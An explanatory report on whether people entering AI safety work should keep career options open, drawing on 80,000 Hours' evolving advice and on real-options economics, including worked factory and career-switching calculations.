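# Option value in AI safety careers, and why options that are never used are often worth little

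## The argument for keeping career options open

AI safety is the effort to stop advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. People who want to work on it often have to choose between starting now and first taking a job or degree that leaves many paths open. The term "option", used in the argument for keeping paths open, comes from finance. An option is the ability, without the obligation, to take a particular step later, and exercising it means taking that step.

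Consider a 23-year-old computer science graduate with an offer from a small non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. She could start next month, but her friends urge her to look at other things first. A PhD in machine learning would qualify her for research posts almost anywhere. A software job at a large technology company would bring savings and a name that employers recognise. A junior government post might one day let her help write the rules for AI. A job at a frontier AI company, one of the firms that build the most capable general models, might in time give her a say in how such a firm handles risk. Her friends say she could still do safety work after any of these, and do it better. But she would do less safety work in the meantime. The impact a person gives up to keep an option open is its holding cost.

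AI safety work includes more than technical research. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that the field also needs people in government and policy, communications, and the management, hiring and accounting that keep an organisation running. Todd compared what is coming to the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Researchers use the term transformative AI for systems that could change society on that scale, or faster.

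Nobody knows when such systems will arrive. A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they give to the possible dates. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd described planning around three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within one to four years and progress then accelerates sharply. In a slower one, growth in computing power brings very powerful systems by the end of the 2030s. In the last, which Todd thinks increasingly unlikely, current methods stall and a long plateau follows. The graduate need not pick one scenario, but her choice depends heavily on how much weight she gives each.

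Her friends are mostly recommending that she build career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials and savings that raise a person's later impact. People can have too little of it. In 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, published in May 2026, Todd tells of Kate, who went straight from university to a non-profit, soon could advance no further, and went back to the corporate sector for several years. She thinks she would have done better to start there. The same article describes the opposite case of Lauren Kuhns, who went on to a psychology PhD despite a nagging doubt, left academia as soon as she finished, and found the degree little help in getting the jobs she wanted. Two anecdotes can't show which mistake is more common, but they do show that the graduate can lose years either way.

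### The premises

In its plainest form the argument for flexibility runs like this:

1. The most valuable work a person could be doing will change during a career, in ways that nobody can foresee at the start.
2. The person will find out what the most valuable work has become.
3. Someone with flexible skills, money and connections can then move to it, while someone who specialised early cannot, or only at great cost.
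4. The gain from moving is larger than the impact lost by staying flexible.

It follows that early in a career flexibility should count for more than immediate impact.

An unpredictable world is not enough to justify keeping options open, though people usually state the argument without comparing the gain from waiting with the loss. Even someone certain that a better job will turn up could do more good by starting now, if that job is only slightly better or comes late.

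There is also some reason to doubt the claim about specialists. Rashida Polk worked as a nurse for eight years, which did nothing obvious to keep a career in technology policy open. She then joined the Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into that field, and 80,000 Hours reports that within two years she was working on committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19. Daniel Ziegler, who was just out of college and could code, studied deep reinforcement learning with a housemate for six weeks and got a research engineering job on OpenAI's safety team. In 80,000 Hours' *How to make career decisions*, also from the 2026 guide, Todd estimates that changing fields usually takes between a few months and a year of retraining. Where that is right, the option to switch remains even if people do nothing to preserve it, and several years in a prestigious job add little flexibility that the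 graduate did not already have. But some options do close, such as an academic career, which normally has to begin soon after the PhD.

### The early case at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical career, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Two of its early articles contain the most explicit defence of flexibility in this literature. *How important is keeping your options open?* is undated, but it probably came out by the middle of 2013, since it does not appear in 80,000 Hours' list of posts from August 2013 to August 2015. *Why and how to keep your options open* dates from November 2014.

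The undated article opens with the rush of elite graduates into finance and consulting. Its author thought this made sense from a selfish point of view, because new graduates have little idea what they will enjoy or be good at, so a first job that can lead to many careers is valuable. People who want to do good have a further reason to keep their options open, because they may also change their minds about which problem matters most. Someone retiring now would have started work when nuclear war was the great issue and neither AIDS nor climate change was yet a concern.

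To quantify this, the author asked several people who had worked on comparing causes at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity's parent organisation, how much more effective the top recommendation of the charity evaluator GiveWell would be in two years. Answers ranged from 50% to 300%, and several respondents expected similar gains to continue after that. The author reasoned that after two years, a person unable to switch causes would be losing 30 to 70% of each year's possible impact, and that over ten years, someone able to switch would have six times the impact of someone who was not. The author concluded that flexibility matters about as much as immediate impact for most people in the movement, and "several times more" for some.

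The sixfold figure depends heavily on compounding. It is roughly the result if the best opportunity doubles in value every two years and the flexible person moves to it each time. The lowest answer in the poll, 50% growth every two years, gives a factor of about 2.6, and the highest gives 68, which is hard to believe. The respondents were also forecasting progress in their own line of research. In the 2014 article, 80,000 Hours conceded that the respondents were probably biased, but argued that even their lowest answer was a strong reason to stay flexible.

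The calculation's omissions matter more. It compares a person who *can* switch with one who cannot, and credits the first with every gain from actually switching. It assumes that nobody stays put out of habit or fails to notice the better cause. It also assumes that staying flexible doesn't reduce a person's initial impact, since both people start with the same amount. The author did acknowledge one difficulty, which was that the poll concerned donations, and a career's impact is probably harder to evaluate than a donation's. On the other hand, so little research on careers existed that progress might come easily. The article called the balance between these two considerations "unclear", but the author still expected people to learn a great deal about how best to use their working lives.

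The history of 80,000 Hours gives better evidence than the poll does that the best cause can change. Todd recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that in 2014 many AI researchers still found worries about AI takeover bizarre. In 2016, after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Todd wrote a short call for more people to work on AI. A reader who had spent the previous years building general quantitative skills could respond more easily than one who had trained for a single job in global health.

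That history gives the graduate less reason to keep her options open than it may seem, though. Most of the expected gain in the early argument came from learning which cause to work on, and she has already chosen hers. It may still be worth waiting to learn other things, such as whether she is any good at research or whether policy will matter more than engineering. But the polling didn't cover those, and she can infer little about changing jobs within a cause from a multiplier for changing causes.

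The undated article gives two considerations on the other side. Immediate impact keeps people motivated, and some knowledge about what works comes only from trying things. The author gave the second little weight, expecting most new knowledge about causes to come from research. That may be fair for comparing established charities, but it fits a young technical field less well, because people there often find out whether an approach works by building it.

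### What keeping options open meant

In the November 2014 article, 80,000 Hours restated the case in everyday terms: people learn about careers, people change, and the world changes too. Forty years earlier, telephone operator had looked like a safe job, and few people had foreseen the job of software engineer. An appendix tabulates how much impact a person gains if better work keeps becoming available.

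In both articles, 80,000 Hours argued that the way to have many options is to be very good at something, a caveat that later discussion tends to omit. It advised readers to commit to paths where they could excel and gain things that are useful in many settings: transferable skills, recognised credentials, a broad network, a public platform and savings. In the undated article, it even said that keeping one's options open often looks much like pursuing immediate impact, because success at something that matters creates options. On this reading, the graduate might have more options after doing outstanding work at the non-profit than after working at a large company where she is one engineer among thousands.

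More than one charity gave this advice. GiveWell's *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice* (2014) summarises a January 2014 call in which the speaker recommended keeping options open early on. The speaker added much the same qualification, that many people underestimate how much they could gain by doing outstanding work where they are.

Still, the 2014 article suggested that people who want to keep both corporate and social-sector careers possible start in a high-status corporate job such as consulting. People move more easily from those jobs into the social sector than the other way round.

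### How the advice changed

By 2023, 80,000 Hours had turned that suggestion into a warning, under the heading "Don't 'keep your options open'" in *How to make your career plan*, a chapter of that year's career guide. After advising thousands of people, the organisation had seen three things go wrong. Some people stayed far too long in a prestigious job, such as consulting, that they knew they did not want. Some chose a middling job for its flexibility over one that might have been outstanding, and ended up with worse options. Others used the phrase as an excuse not to think. 80,000 Hours published no counts, so this is testimony from advisers who saw many cases, mainly of people unsure enough to ask for advice.

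The 2023 chapter still allowed that someone extremely uncertain could reasonably build transferable career capital and return to the plan later. It mainly recommended moving through three stages: explore, build career capital, then use it on pressing problems. People who think their problem is urgent, as many do about AI safety, and who expect opportunities to be better now than in ten years, have a reason to move to the last stage early, with less preparation.

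Todd kept that structure when he rewrote the chapter in 2026. The new version of 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* advises readers to build the best transferable career capital they can instead of keeping their options open, which might mean joining a start-up where an earlier reader would have joined Deloitte. This is close to what the 2014 article meant. But the new version reverses the advice to take a corporate first job, and it drops the slogan about keeping options open, which readers had evidently taken as permission to wait.

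80,000 Hours did not move steadily towards advising readers to "start now". When it launched its new series on building skills, it explained that many readers had come away from its site undervaluing career capital and were choosing jobs for immediate impact alone.

Todd's current framework for comparing jobs has five parts, and the graduate could score each of her offers on all of them. Immediate impact is how pressing the problem is and how much a typical person in the job contributes to solving it. Career capital is how much the job speeds her progress towards her longer-term goals or otherwise opens up good options. Personal fit is how well she would perform over several years, compared with the typical person. Supportive conditions include pay, colleagues, location and the rest of her life. Exploration value is highest when a path might be outstanding, she is unsure about it, and the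 job would let her find out.

Flexibility counts here partly as career capital and partly as exploration value, rather than as a separate factor. Todd said on The Cognitive Revolution that both have become "a bit less weighted" as AI timelines have shortened, but that nobody should ignore them, since a year of training can be worthwhile even within five years. Todd says the weights depend on a person's time horizon, the period over which their work can still affect the outcome. That period may continue after transformative AI arrives, and in a slow transition there could be useful things to do for another ten or fifteen years.

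### The habit of collecting options

Mihir Desai, a finance professor at Harvard Business School, gives a more hostile account from outside AI safety. In The Harvard Crimson in May 2017, he wrote about students who say they want to "maximize optionality". He grants the appeal, since the holder of a financial option gains if the world moves one way and is protected if it moves the other. But he thinks careers do not work like that, because acquiring options becomes a habit. In his example, a Yale graduate goes to McKinsey, then to Harvard Business School, then to Goldman Sachs, then to Blackstone. Each step is a safety net that should make it easier to take a risk, but the graduate never takes one. The pay and the company are too good to leave, and the ambition that the options were meant to serve fades.

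Desai also offers a less flattering explanation, that these students may simply have been averse to risk and wanted flexibility all along. If the jobs change people, then someone with a firm purpose could lose it, and the graduate should worry about her friends' suggestions. If cautious people merely choose such jobs, she may be in less danger than the story of the Yale graduate implies. The essay's evidence can't establish which explanation is right. It comes from conversations in a professor's office, and the estimate that ten people get trapped for every one whose dream it really was is a figure of speech.

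In 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, from the 2026 guide, Todd rejects a wholly negative view of consulting and finance. He reports working with many people who learned a lot in such jobs and later moved to something more meaningful, though he adds that there are often faster routes. The early articles assumed that everyone would leave as soon as something better came along, while Desai expects hardly anyone to. The graduate with an offer from the non-profit has to decide before she knows whether she would leave, so she needs to know when an option is worth what she gives up to keep it.

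## How economists value the ability to wait

Economists have studied the graduate's problem in decisions about factories, oil wells and forests. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains why a firm that could invest later should sometimes wait, even when a project's expected income, in today's money, exceeds its cost. Business schools usually teach that the firm should invest in that case. A chance to invest now or later resembles a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price within a set period. A firm that invests uses up its option and can no longer wait to see how the market turns out.

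Waiting has value only if three conditions hold. The firm must be uncertain about something that matters to the decision. Information about it must arrive while the firm can still act on it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. The decision must also be costly to reverse, because a firm that could recover all its money could build first and sell if the news was bad.

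Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where governments cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, but also cannot undo the warming that happens while they wait. Similarly, a person who spends three years keeping options open cannot get those years back.

### The factory example

The standard example comes from *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can build a factory for $1,600 but can never sell it. The factory starts production immediately, makes one widget a year forever and costs nothing to run. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there forever. The interest rate is 10%.

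Suppose the firm builds now. It pays $1,600 and sells its first widget for $200. From next year it can expect an average of $200 a year, and at 10% interest a permanent income of that size is worth 200/0.1, or $2,000, today. So building now is worth

−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = $600.

The firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. Half the time the price falls, and the firm spends nothing and earns nothing. The other half of the time it gets $300 a year for ever, worth $3,000 today, and pays $1,600 a year from now, which is equivalent to $1,455 today. Waiting is therefore worth

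½ × (3,000 − 1,455) = $773.

The real option value is the expected value of waiting and deciding later minus the expected value of committing now, which here is $173. The lecture slides *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets* express the same gain as a price. A firm that must decide today and pays $1,600 is as well off as one that can wait but must pay $1,980.

The $173 is the value of avoiding a possible loss, minus the cost of delay. By waiting, the firm loses this year's $200 of sales but saves $145 in interest on the building cost, so delay costs it $55. If the firm built now and the price fell, it would own a factory worth $1,100 that had cost $1,600. A 50% chance of avoiding that $500 loss next year is worth $227 today. Subtracting the cost of delay leaves $173 (figures here and below may be off by a dollar because of rounding). If the price goes up, the firm would have done slightly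 better to build at once.

Small changes to the numbers show that waiting loses its advantage when any one of the three conditions fails. If the price could only move to $250 or $150, the firm would still face uncertainty, but the news could not change its decision because it would want the factory in either case. Waiting would then be worth $545, less than building now. If the price took four years to change instead of one, waiting for the news would be worth $581, also less than building now. And if the firm could sell the factory next year for more than $1,480, it should build at once and sell if the price fell. Because $1,480 is fairly close to the factory's full cost, even a modest loss on selling can make waiting worthwhile.

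Whether to wait also depends on the odds. In the 1990 version of the example, where every dollar amount is half as large, Pindyck found that the firm should build immediately if the chance of a price rise is above 88%. A firm that is nearly sure the price will rise has little reason to wait and find out.

### If the opportunity may not last

Dixit and Pindyck's firm can be certain that the opportunity will still exist next year. Suppose instead that there is a chance *p* that it disappears before then, perhaps because another company takes the only suitable site. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*) × $773. This equals the $600 from building now when *p* is 1 − 600/773, or about 22%. If the risk is any higher, the firm should build now, even though it would learn everything it wants to know by waiting a year.

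The same arithmetic applies if no rival can take the site but the manager might fail to act. Suppose there is a 22% chance that, when the price rises, the manager does nothing because other business has taken over or the existing work has become comfortable. The firm loses the same amount as it would from an equal chance of a rival taking the site.

With either risk alone, waiting is still better than building now. It is worth $695 with a 10% chance of losing the site, or $657 with a 15% chance of an inattentive manager. With both risks, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.85 × 773, or $591, so the firm should build now.

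The 22% is the chance of losing the site if the price rises, which is the only case where the firm would want it. Losing the site after the price has fallen costs the firm nothing. If rivals take sites only when widgets are expensive, an overall risk of just over 11% is enough to make investing now the better choice, because all of that risk falls in the half of cases where the price rises. An option that disappears when it becomes attractive is worth much less than its average chance of survival suggests.

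A manager who waits a year and then builds regardless of how the price has changed gets $545, less than they would have got by building immediately.

### Three meanings of option value

Economists use "option value" for at least three different things, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

The oldest concept of option value goes back to the economist Burton Weisbrod in 1964. It concerns what people would pay to keep a park open even though they may never visit it. The OECD chapter defines it technically as the most people would pay in advance for access, minus the benefit they can expect from it beyond what they pay. It arises because people dislike risk, and it can be positive or negative. It doesn't require anyone to learn anything or make a later decision. A person who feels better knowing that she could still become a lawyer may be getting this kind of value. That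 is a real benefit to her, but not a reason to think she will do more good.

Quasi-option value comes from work on irreversible environmental damage. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced it in 1974, and Hanemann analysed it further in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). A typical case is a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farming. Officials know roughly what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest would be worth if they kept it. If they wait, they can still clear it next year, but they can't restore it once it's cleared. Quasi-option value is what someone who waits gains from being able to use new information.

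Real option value, in Dixit and Pindyck's sense, compares waiting with acting now. The factory needs only three quantities to keep the two apart. Let *N* be the value of acting now, *L* the value of waiting and then deciding with the new information, and *P* the value of waiting without learning anything. Then:

- real option value = *L* − *N* = 773 − 600 = $173
- quasi-option value = *L* − *P* = 773 − 545 = $227

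Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives Dixit and Pindyck's full definition, which for the factory is max(*L*, *N*) − max(*N*, 0), where 0 is the value of never building. This is never negative, because a person with an option doesn't have to wait. When the plain difference *L* − *N* is negative, its size is the amount a person loses by waiting.

A positive quasi-option value does not by itself justify waiting, because it leaves out what the firm could have earned in the meantime. Suppose widgets sell for $400 this year and next year's prospects stay the same. Building now is worth $800 and waiting is still worth $773, so the firm should build. But the quasi-option value is still $227, because neither *L* nor *P* includes this year's sales. The conference paper *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) shows more generally that each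 extra dollar of present income reduces the real option value by a dollar, until it reaches zero, but does not change the quasi-option value.

In an example from Traeger, waiting can bring useful information, but acting now is still better because later benefits count for less. A project costs 1 unit and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so doing it now is worth 1 on average. If a benefit one period later counts for only 60% as much, waiting is worth 0.6 without new information and 0.9 with it. The difference, 0.3, is the quasi-option value. Waiting is better only if later benefits count for more than two-thirds as much as present ones. For people who think their work will matter much less in a few years, acting now can likewise be better even if they would learn a lot by waiting.

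Specialists have confused these concepts too. Fisher argued in 2000 that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was the same as the environmental economists'. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate (2005) found errors in his proof. They split real option value into the value of information and a "postponement value", *P* − *N*, which for the factory is −$55. The OECD chapter starts from the environmental concept, but its final formula subtracts the better of acting now and never acting, which is closer to Dixit and Pindyck. So to interpret a claim that a choice has "positive option value", the reader needs to know which value was subtracted from which.

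There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over three-quarters of what people would pay for the improvement. The survey was small and asked about hypothetical payments, so the Costa Rican result seems the safer guide. It may well be more important to get the basic comparison between two choices right than to refine an estimate of the value of flexibility.

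### Learning without waiting

Waiting is one way to get information, and often an expensive one. The value of information is the gain from learning something before a decision, however a person learns it. If a forecaster could tell the firm today what next year's price will be, the firm would build at once if the price were going to rise, making $1,600 after costs, and otherwise wouldn't build. On average, it would make $800.

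A firm that has to decide today should therefore pay up to $200 for the forecast, since without it the firm would build and expect $600. A firm that can wait should pay only up to $27, because it will get the same information for free next year and its only loss from waiting is the cost of a year's delay in the good case. Buying information now and waiting for it are substitutes. If the graduate can find out in a two-month trial project whether she is good at research, she has much less reason to keep her options open for several years to find out.

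In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (2013) describe the value of information as a test of whether learning something could change the recommended decision. For many uncertainties, it could not. A person may be very unsure when transformative AI will arrive but would still take the same job whichever plausible arrival date turned out to be right, so waiting to find out would not help her with this decision.

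Chávez and Shachter also define a choice as "brittle" if, averaged over everything that might happen, it falls far short of what would have been best in each case. They prove that the least brittle choice in this sense is the one with the highest expected value. Someone who has already worked out the expected value of each job, including what she could do afterwards, would therefore be counting flexibility twice if she added points for it. Under their second definition, which is based on how far new information could change a person's beliefs, the most flexible choice is not always the best.

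All these calculations depend on a question that someone could in principle answer, such as what the price of widgets will be next year. They cannot handle what Chávez and Shachter call "Large World" uncertainty, which covers possibilities the decision-maker has not thought of. There is still some case for flexibility here, since the early career advice was based partly on changes that nobody could foresee. But a person cannot prepare for everything, and a plan that is flexible about known risks may not help with an unknown one.

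### What raises or lowers the value

The price of widgets changes only once. Pindyck also sets out a more realistic model, due to Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, in which the value of a project fluctuates all the time and the opportunity never expires. The firm should then invest once the project is worth *b*/(*b* − 1) times its cost, where

*b* = ½ − (*r* − *d*)/*s*² + √{[(*r* − *d*)/*s*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*s*²}.

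Here *r* is the interest rate, *s* is the volatility (roughly, how much the project's value tends to change in a year), and *d* is the income the firm gives up each year by waiting, as a share of the project's value. With *r* and *d* at 4% and *s* at 20%, *b* is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs, a much stricter standard than the business-school rule.

Raising the volatility to 30% moves the threshold from 2 to about 2.8 times the cost. More uncertainty makes the option more valuable, because the firm benefits from good outcomes and can decline bad ones. It also makes the firm slower to act. Pindyck points to the oil companies of the mid-1980s, which paid more than ever for the right to drill offshore while spending less on developing their fields. Holding many unused options is not in itself evidence of irrational behavior.

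But uncertainty doesn't always make an option more valuable. In *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation*, Alexander and Chen (2018) modelled a cautious investor who could buy a project at its market price at the time of purchase. Raising the volatility from 20% to 40% cut the option's value from about $242,000 to about $1,100. Because the investor couldn't lock in a price, higher volatility only added to the risk of loss. People who care mainly about the total good they do have less reason to be this cautious, though they may still worry about their own income.

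Income forgone works in the opposite direction. In finance, this income is the dividend, which goes to the owner of a share but not to the holder of an option on it. If a share pays no dividend, the holder of a call option has no reason to exercise it before the last day. Higher dividends make waiting more expensive. Doubling *d* to 8% in the formula lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.4, and if *d* is extremely high, the firm is back to choosing between investing now and never investing. The graduate's equivalent of the dividend is her holding cost.

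An option is also worth less the sooner it expires. Pindyck's examples are a patent near the end of its term and a market that has room for only one firm and that a competitor is about to enter. The rule of investing only when a project is worth twice its cost assumes that the firm can wait forever. Grasselli (2018), in *Getting real with Real Options*, calculated thresholds for options with a fixed life and found that the formula for options that never expire is a poor approximation when only a couple of years remain. Someone with a few years to act should accept some opportunities that an investor with more time would turn down.

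An option's value also depends on how often its holder reconsiders. Most models assume that the holder can act at any moment, but a company board may meet only once a month. Alexander and Chen varied the frequency of decisions for a five-year option to buy a $1 million project at a fixed price. For a cautious investor, the option was worth about $49,000 with one decision a year, $71,000 with two, $86,000 with four and $93,000 with twelve. For an investor indifferent to risk, going from yearly to monthly decisions added only about 5%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of frequency, because more frequent decisions also moved the last chance to act closer to the end of the five years. Still, the cautious investor got most of the benefit by moving from yearly to quarterly decisions, which suggests that a person doesn't need to reconsider constantly.

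### Why careers have no market price

Financial option prices rest on a method that the graduate cannot use. In Pindyck's example, the owner of the right to build a widget factory also promises to deliver 8.5 widgets next year at a price fixed in advance. If the widget price rises, the factory gains value but the promise becomes more costly to keep, and if it falls, the reverse happens. With exactly 8.5 widgets, these gains and losses cancel, so the owner's position carries no risk. A riskless position must earn the ordinary rate of interest, and that condition alone sets the value of the right to build at $773. All traders must therefore agree on that figure, whether they are bold or cautious.

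The method needs an asset whose price moves in step with the thing the option is about. No such asset exists for the graduate's future usefulness to AI safety, and she cannot insure herself against turning out to be a mediocre researcher. She can still compare her choices by estimating probabilities and consequences, as in the factory calculation at the start. But Pindyck notes that no theory then determines how heavily to discount the future. Alexander and Chen add that the value then depends on the decision-maker's beliefs and attitude to risk, so two people with the same job offers can reasonably value them very differently.

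The idea still has some use. Grasselli found that the freedom to choose when to invest keeps some value even if the investor can hedge none of the risk, although a strong aversion to risk removes most of it. But the precision does not carry over to careers. Even for ordinary investments, *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026), a review of 131 papers, found that researchers mostly test their results by changing one assumption at a time, which hides the effect of several changing together. That effect can matter a lot, as with the unreliable manager and the vulnerable site, where a test of either risk alone would have supported waiting.

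The other assumption that fails is that the holder will exercise the option whenever doing so is best. The formulas express it with "max", which selects the better of acting and not acting at each date. This is a reasonable simplification for a traded option, because a holder who has lost interest can sell it to someone who will use it. The graduate cannot sell her option to join the non-profit in five years, so if she would not take the job then, the option is worth nothing to AI safety.

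## What makes a career option valuable

A person who takes a job for the options it opens gains from them only if the post she has in mind is still open to her later, moving to it has turned out to be better than staying, and she actually moves. The formula below combines these conditions. It is this report's own simplification of the economists' calculation, and nobody has tested it on real careers.

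net value = (chance the option is still open) × (chance that switching turns out better) × (chance of use) × (gain from switching) − holding cost

The chance of use is the probability that she exercises the option, given that it is still open and exercising it would be better.

Suppose the graduate is choosing between the non-profit and the software company. If she never left the software company, she would do one unit less good there than at the non-profit, so her holding cost is 1. But the software job would let her move later to a government post that the non-profit job would put out of reach. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the post will still be open to her in five years and, if it is, a 50% chance that moving would be better than staying. In those cases moving would gain 10 units. She also knows that she tends to stay where she is, and puts her chance of use at 20%. The option's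 net value is then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −0.4,

and she should join the non-profit. With a chance of use of 50%, the same option would be worth +0.5. She breaks even at one third, which is the holding cost divided by the product of the other three terms.

People who want flexibility usually work on the first term, by collecting credentials and contacts that keep posts within reach. In this example, that cannot help enough, because even if the graduate could guarantee that the government post stayed open, she would only break even at a 20% chance of using it.

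Having more options has a similar limit. Chen (2026), in *The Three Axes of Success*, proposes measuring a person's "optionality" by the number of career changes she could make without losing what she has built up. This measure leaves out whether she would make any of them. More options make it likelier that at least one is open and better than her current job, but those two probabilities cannot rise above 100%. With a gain of 10 and a cost of 1, someone whose chance of use is below 10% loses on average however many options she has. Chen makes the general point about a different formula, for a job's social impact, which also multiplies its terms, so a high score on one cannot make up for a score near zero on another.

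### What she could do and what she would do

Some people may object to treating their own inertia as a fact about the job market. The graduate *could* move when the time came, so perhaps she should plan to. Philosophers have argued about this for decades. Holly Smith devised the standard case in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes it. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and does it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then does nothing, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to review the paper, but if she agrees, she will not do it.

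Possibilists say that the professor ought to agree, because the best course open to her is to agree and then do the review. Actualists say that she ought to decline, because she would not in fact do the review if she agreed. Most people are less sure how they will behave, so for them the answer depends on how likely they are to follow through. Suppose that agreeing and doing the review leads to the first-rate offer, worth 10, declining leads to the second-rate offer, worth 5, and agreeing without doing the review leads to no offer, worth 0. The professor then does more good in expectation by agreeing only if the chance that she will do the review is above one half.

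The career formula is consistent with actualism, which is somewhat uncomfortable because it lets a person's weakness count as a reason to ask less of her. But the graduate can believe that she ought to move when the time comes and still need to forecast whether she will. A low forecast doesn't have to imply weakness, since people also fail to follow through because of ignorance or lack of skill, according to the encyclopedia entry.

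### Estimating the other terms

The first term should include only the probability that the job adds. The graduate might reach the government post from the non-profit, much as Rashida Polk got into technology policy from nursing. Suppose the graduate has a 60% chance of having the post open to her after the software job and a 40% chance after the non-profit job. The software job then adds only 20 percentage points, and even if she were certain to use the option, she would only break even (0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × 10 − 1 = 0).

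People probably tend to overestimate option value. Shah's *Optionality and Career Choice* starts from the "optimizer's curse", which James Smith and Robert Winkler described in 2006. Someone who compares several choices using imperfect estimates and takes the highest-rated one will on average be disappointed, because errors in its favour helped it to come top. If flexibility helped a prestigious job to come top, the person has probably overrated its flexibility. Shah concludes that students should go straight to the high-impact work they have in mind. The curse alone doesn't support that, because it applies just as much to a non-profit job that came top. But an option's value is the product of four guesses, which usually makes it less reliable than an estimate of what a job will achieve this year, so it should be discounted more.

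A large enough gain can outweigh all these doubts. In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd suggested that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. If the gain from switching were 100 instead of 10, the graduate's option would be worth +5 even at a 20% chance of use, and she would break even at about 3%. This is a serious argument for years of preparation, but few people who enter government rise that far. If her chance of reaching such a post were only 6% instead of 60%, that would cancel out the larger gain, and the option would again be worth −0.4.

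In *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, Stange estimated the value of a similar option, American students' ability to leave college once they find out how well it suits them. He used the college transcripts of a cohort of young men to compare students who decide year by year with the same students committing in advance to a fixed amount of college. Deciding year by year was worth $14,900 in 1992 dollars to the average high school graduate, or 14% of the total value of being able to attend college. The share was 32% for people closer to indifferent about attending, because new information could more easily change their decision.

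The value comes from being able to stop, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the first half of college leaves a student 1 unit worse off, and the second half will leave her either 4 units better off or 4 units worse off, with equal probability. If she had to commit to the whole course, she would not go. If she can stop halfway, once she knows which outcome to expect, her expected gain is −1 + ½ × 4, or 1. But if there is a 50% chance that she would continue even when she should stop, her expected gain falls to zero. Stange's estimate doesn't account for this inertia, because he assumes that students do whatever they expect to be best for them.

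The students also got their option by starting college. About 60% of its value came from what they learned in the first year, which they could not have learned by putting college off. The graduate's nearest equivalent is to join the non-profit and leave if it goes badly, and she doesn't have to give anything up to keep that option open.

### Forty years of doubling

The career formula covers one decision. In the appendix to its 2014 article, 80,000 Hours looked at a whole working life, in which better work keeps turning up. Everyone in the example starts by producing one unit of impact every five years. A person who never moves produces 8 units over 40 years. A person who moves once, after five years, to work that is twice as good produces 15. And a person who moves to work twice as good every five years produces

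1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 255.

Doubling every five years was a cautious assumption, since even the lowest answer in the charity's poll implies nearly a threefold rise in that time. The example's weakness is that the flexible person has to move seven times without missing a chance. She also has to keep her influence for the full 40 years, because half of the 255 units come in the last five years and three-quarters in the last ten.

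Both assumptions can be relaxed. Let *s* be the chance that a person's influence survives each five-year period, and *q* the chance that she switches at each opportunity. Switching doubles her impact, which otherwise stays the same, so each opportunity multiplies it by 1 + *q* on average. Allowing for survival, her expected impact in each period is *s*(1 + *q*) times that in the period before. Her expected total over eight periods is the sum of (*s*(1 + *q*))^*k* for *k* = 0 to 7.

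| Chance that influence survives each five years | Never switches | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 16.5 | 49.3 | 255 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 7.0 | 16.5 | 69.9 |
| 50% | 1.99 | 2.46 | 3.6 | 8 |

The top right figure is the original result. If the person's influence always survives but she takes only one opportunity in five, her total drops from 255 to 16.5. If she takes every opportunity but has only a 50% chance of keeping her influence through each period, it drops to 8, compared with 2.0 for someone who never switches. With both problems, she can expect 2.46, compared with 1.99 if she never switches. She would lose that gain and finish with 1.97 if holding the option reduced what she achieved by 20% in every period. If the reduction applied only in the first five years, she would finish with 2.26 and keep more than half of the gain.

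A 50% chance of losing all influence every five years is about a 13% chance each year. Whether that estimate is too pessimistic depends on AI timelines and on what people can still do after transformative AI arrives.

The calculation makes several other simplifying assumptions:

- Work twice as good turns up exactly every five years.
- The chances of surviving and switching stay the same throughout, and neither depends on the other or on what has happened before.
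- Influence never returns once it has gone.
- The person who commits to one job never moves and never gets any better at it.
- A person who misses an opportunity never makes up the lost doubling.

The last assumption lowers the value of flexibility. Someone who first switches after ten years might go straight to the best work available, which by then is four times as good as the work she started with. If every switch leads to the best work available at the time, a person who takes one opportunity in five expects 88 units instead of 16.5 when influence always survives. With a 50% chance of survival, she expects 3.8 instead of 2.46, and a 20% holding cost would still leave her well ahead of the person who never moves. A few late moves can therefore be worth a lot if the best work is still open to newcomers. In a field where the best work requires years of experience, the original assumption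 is closer to the truth.

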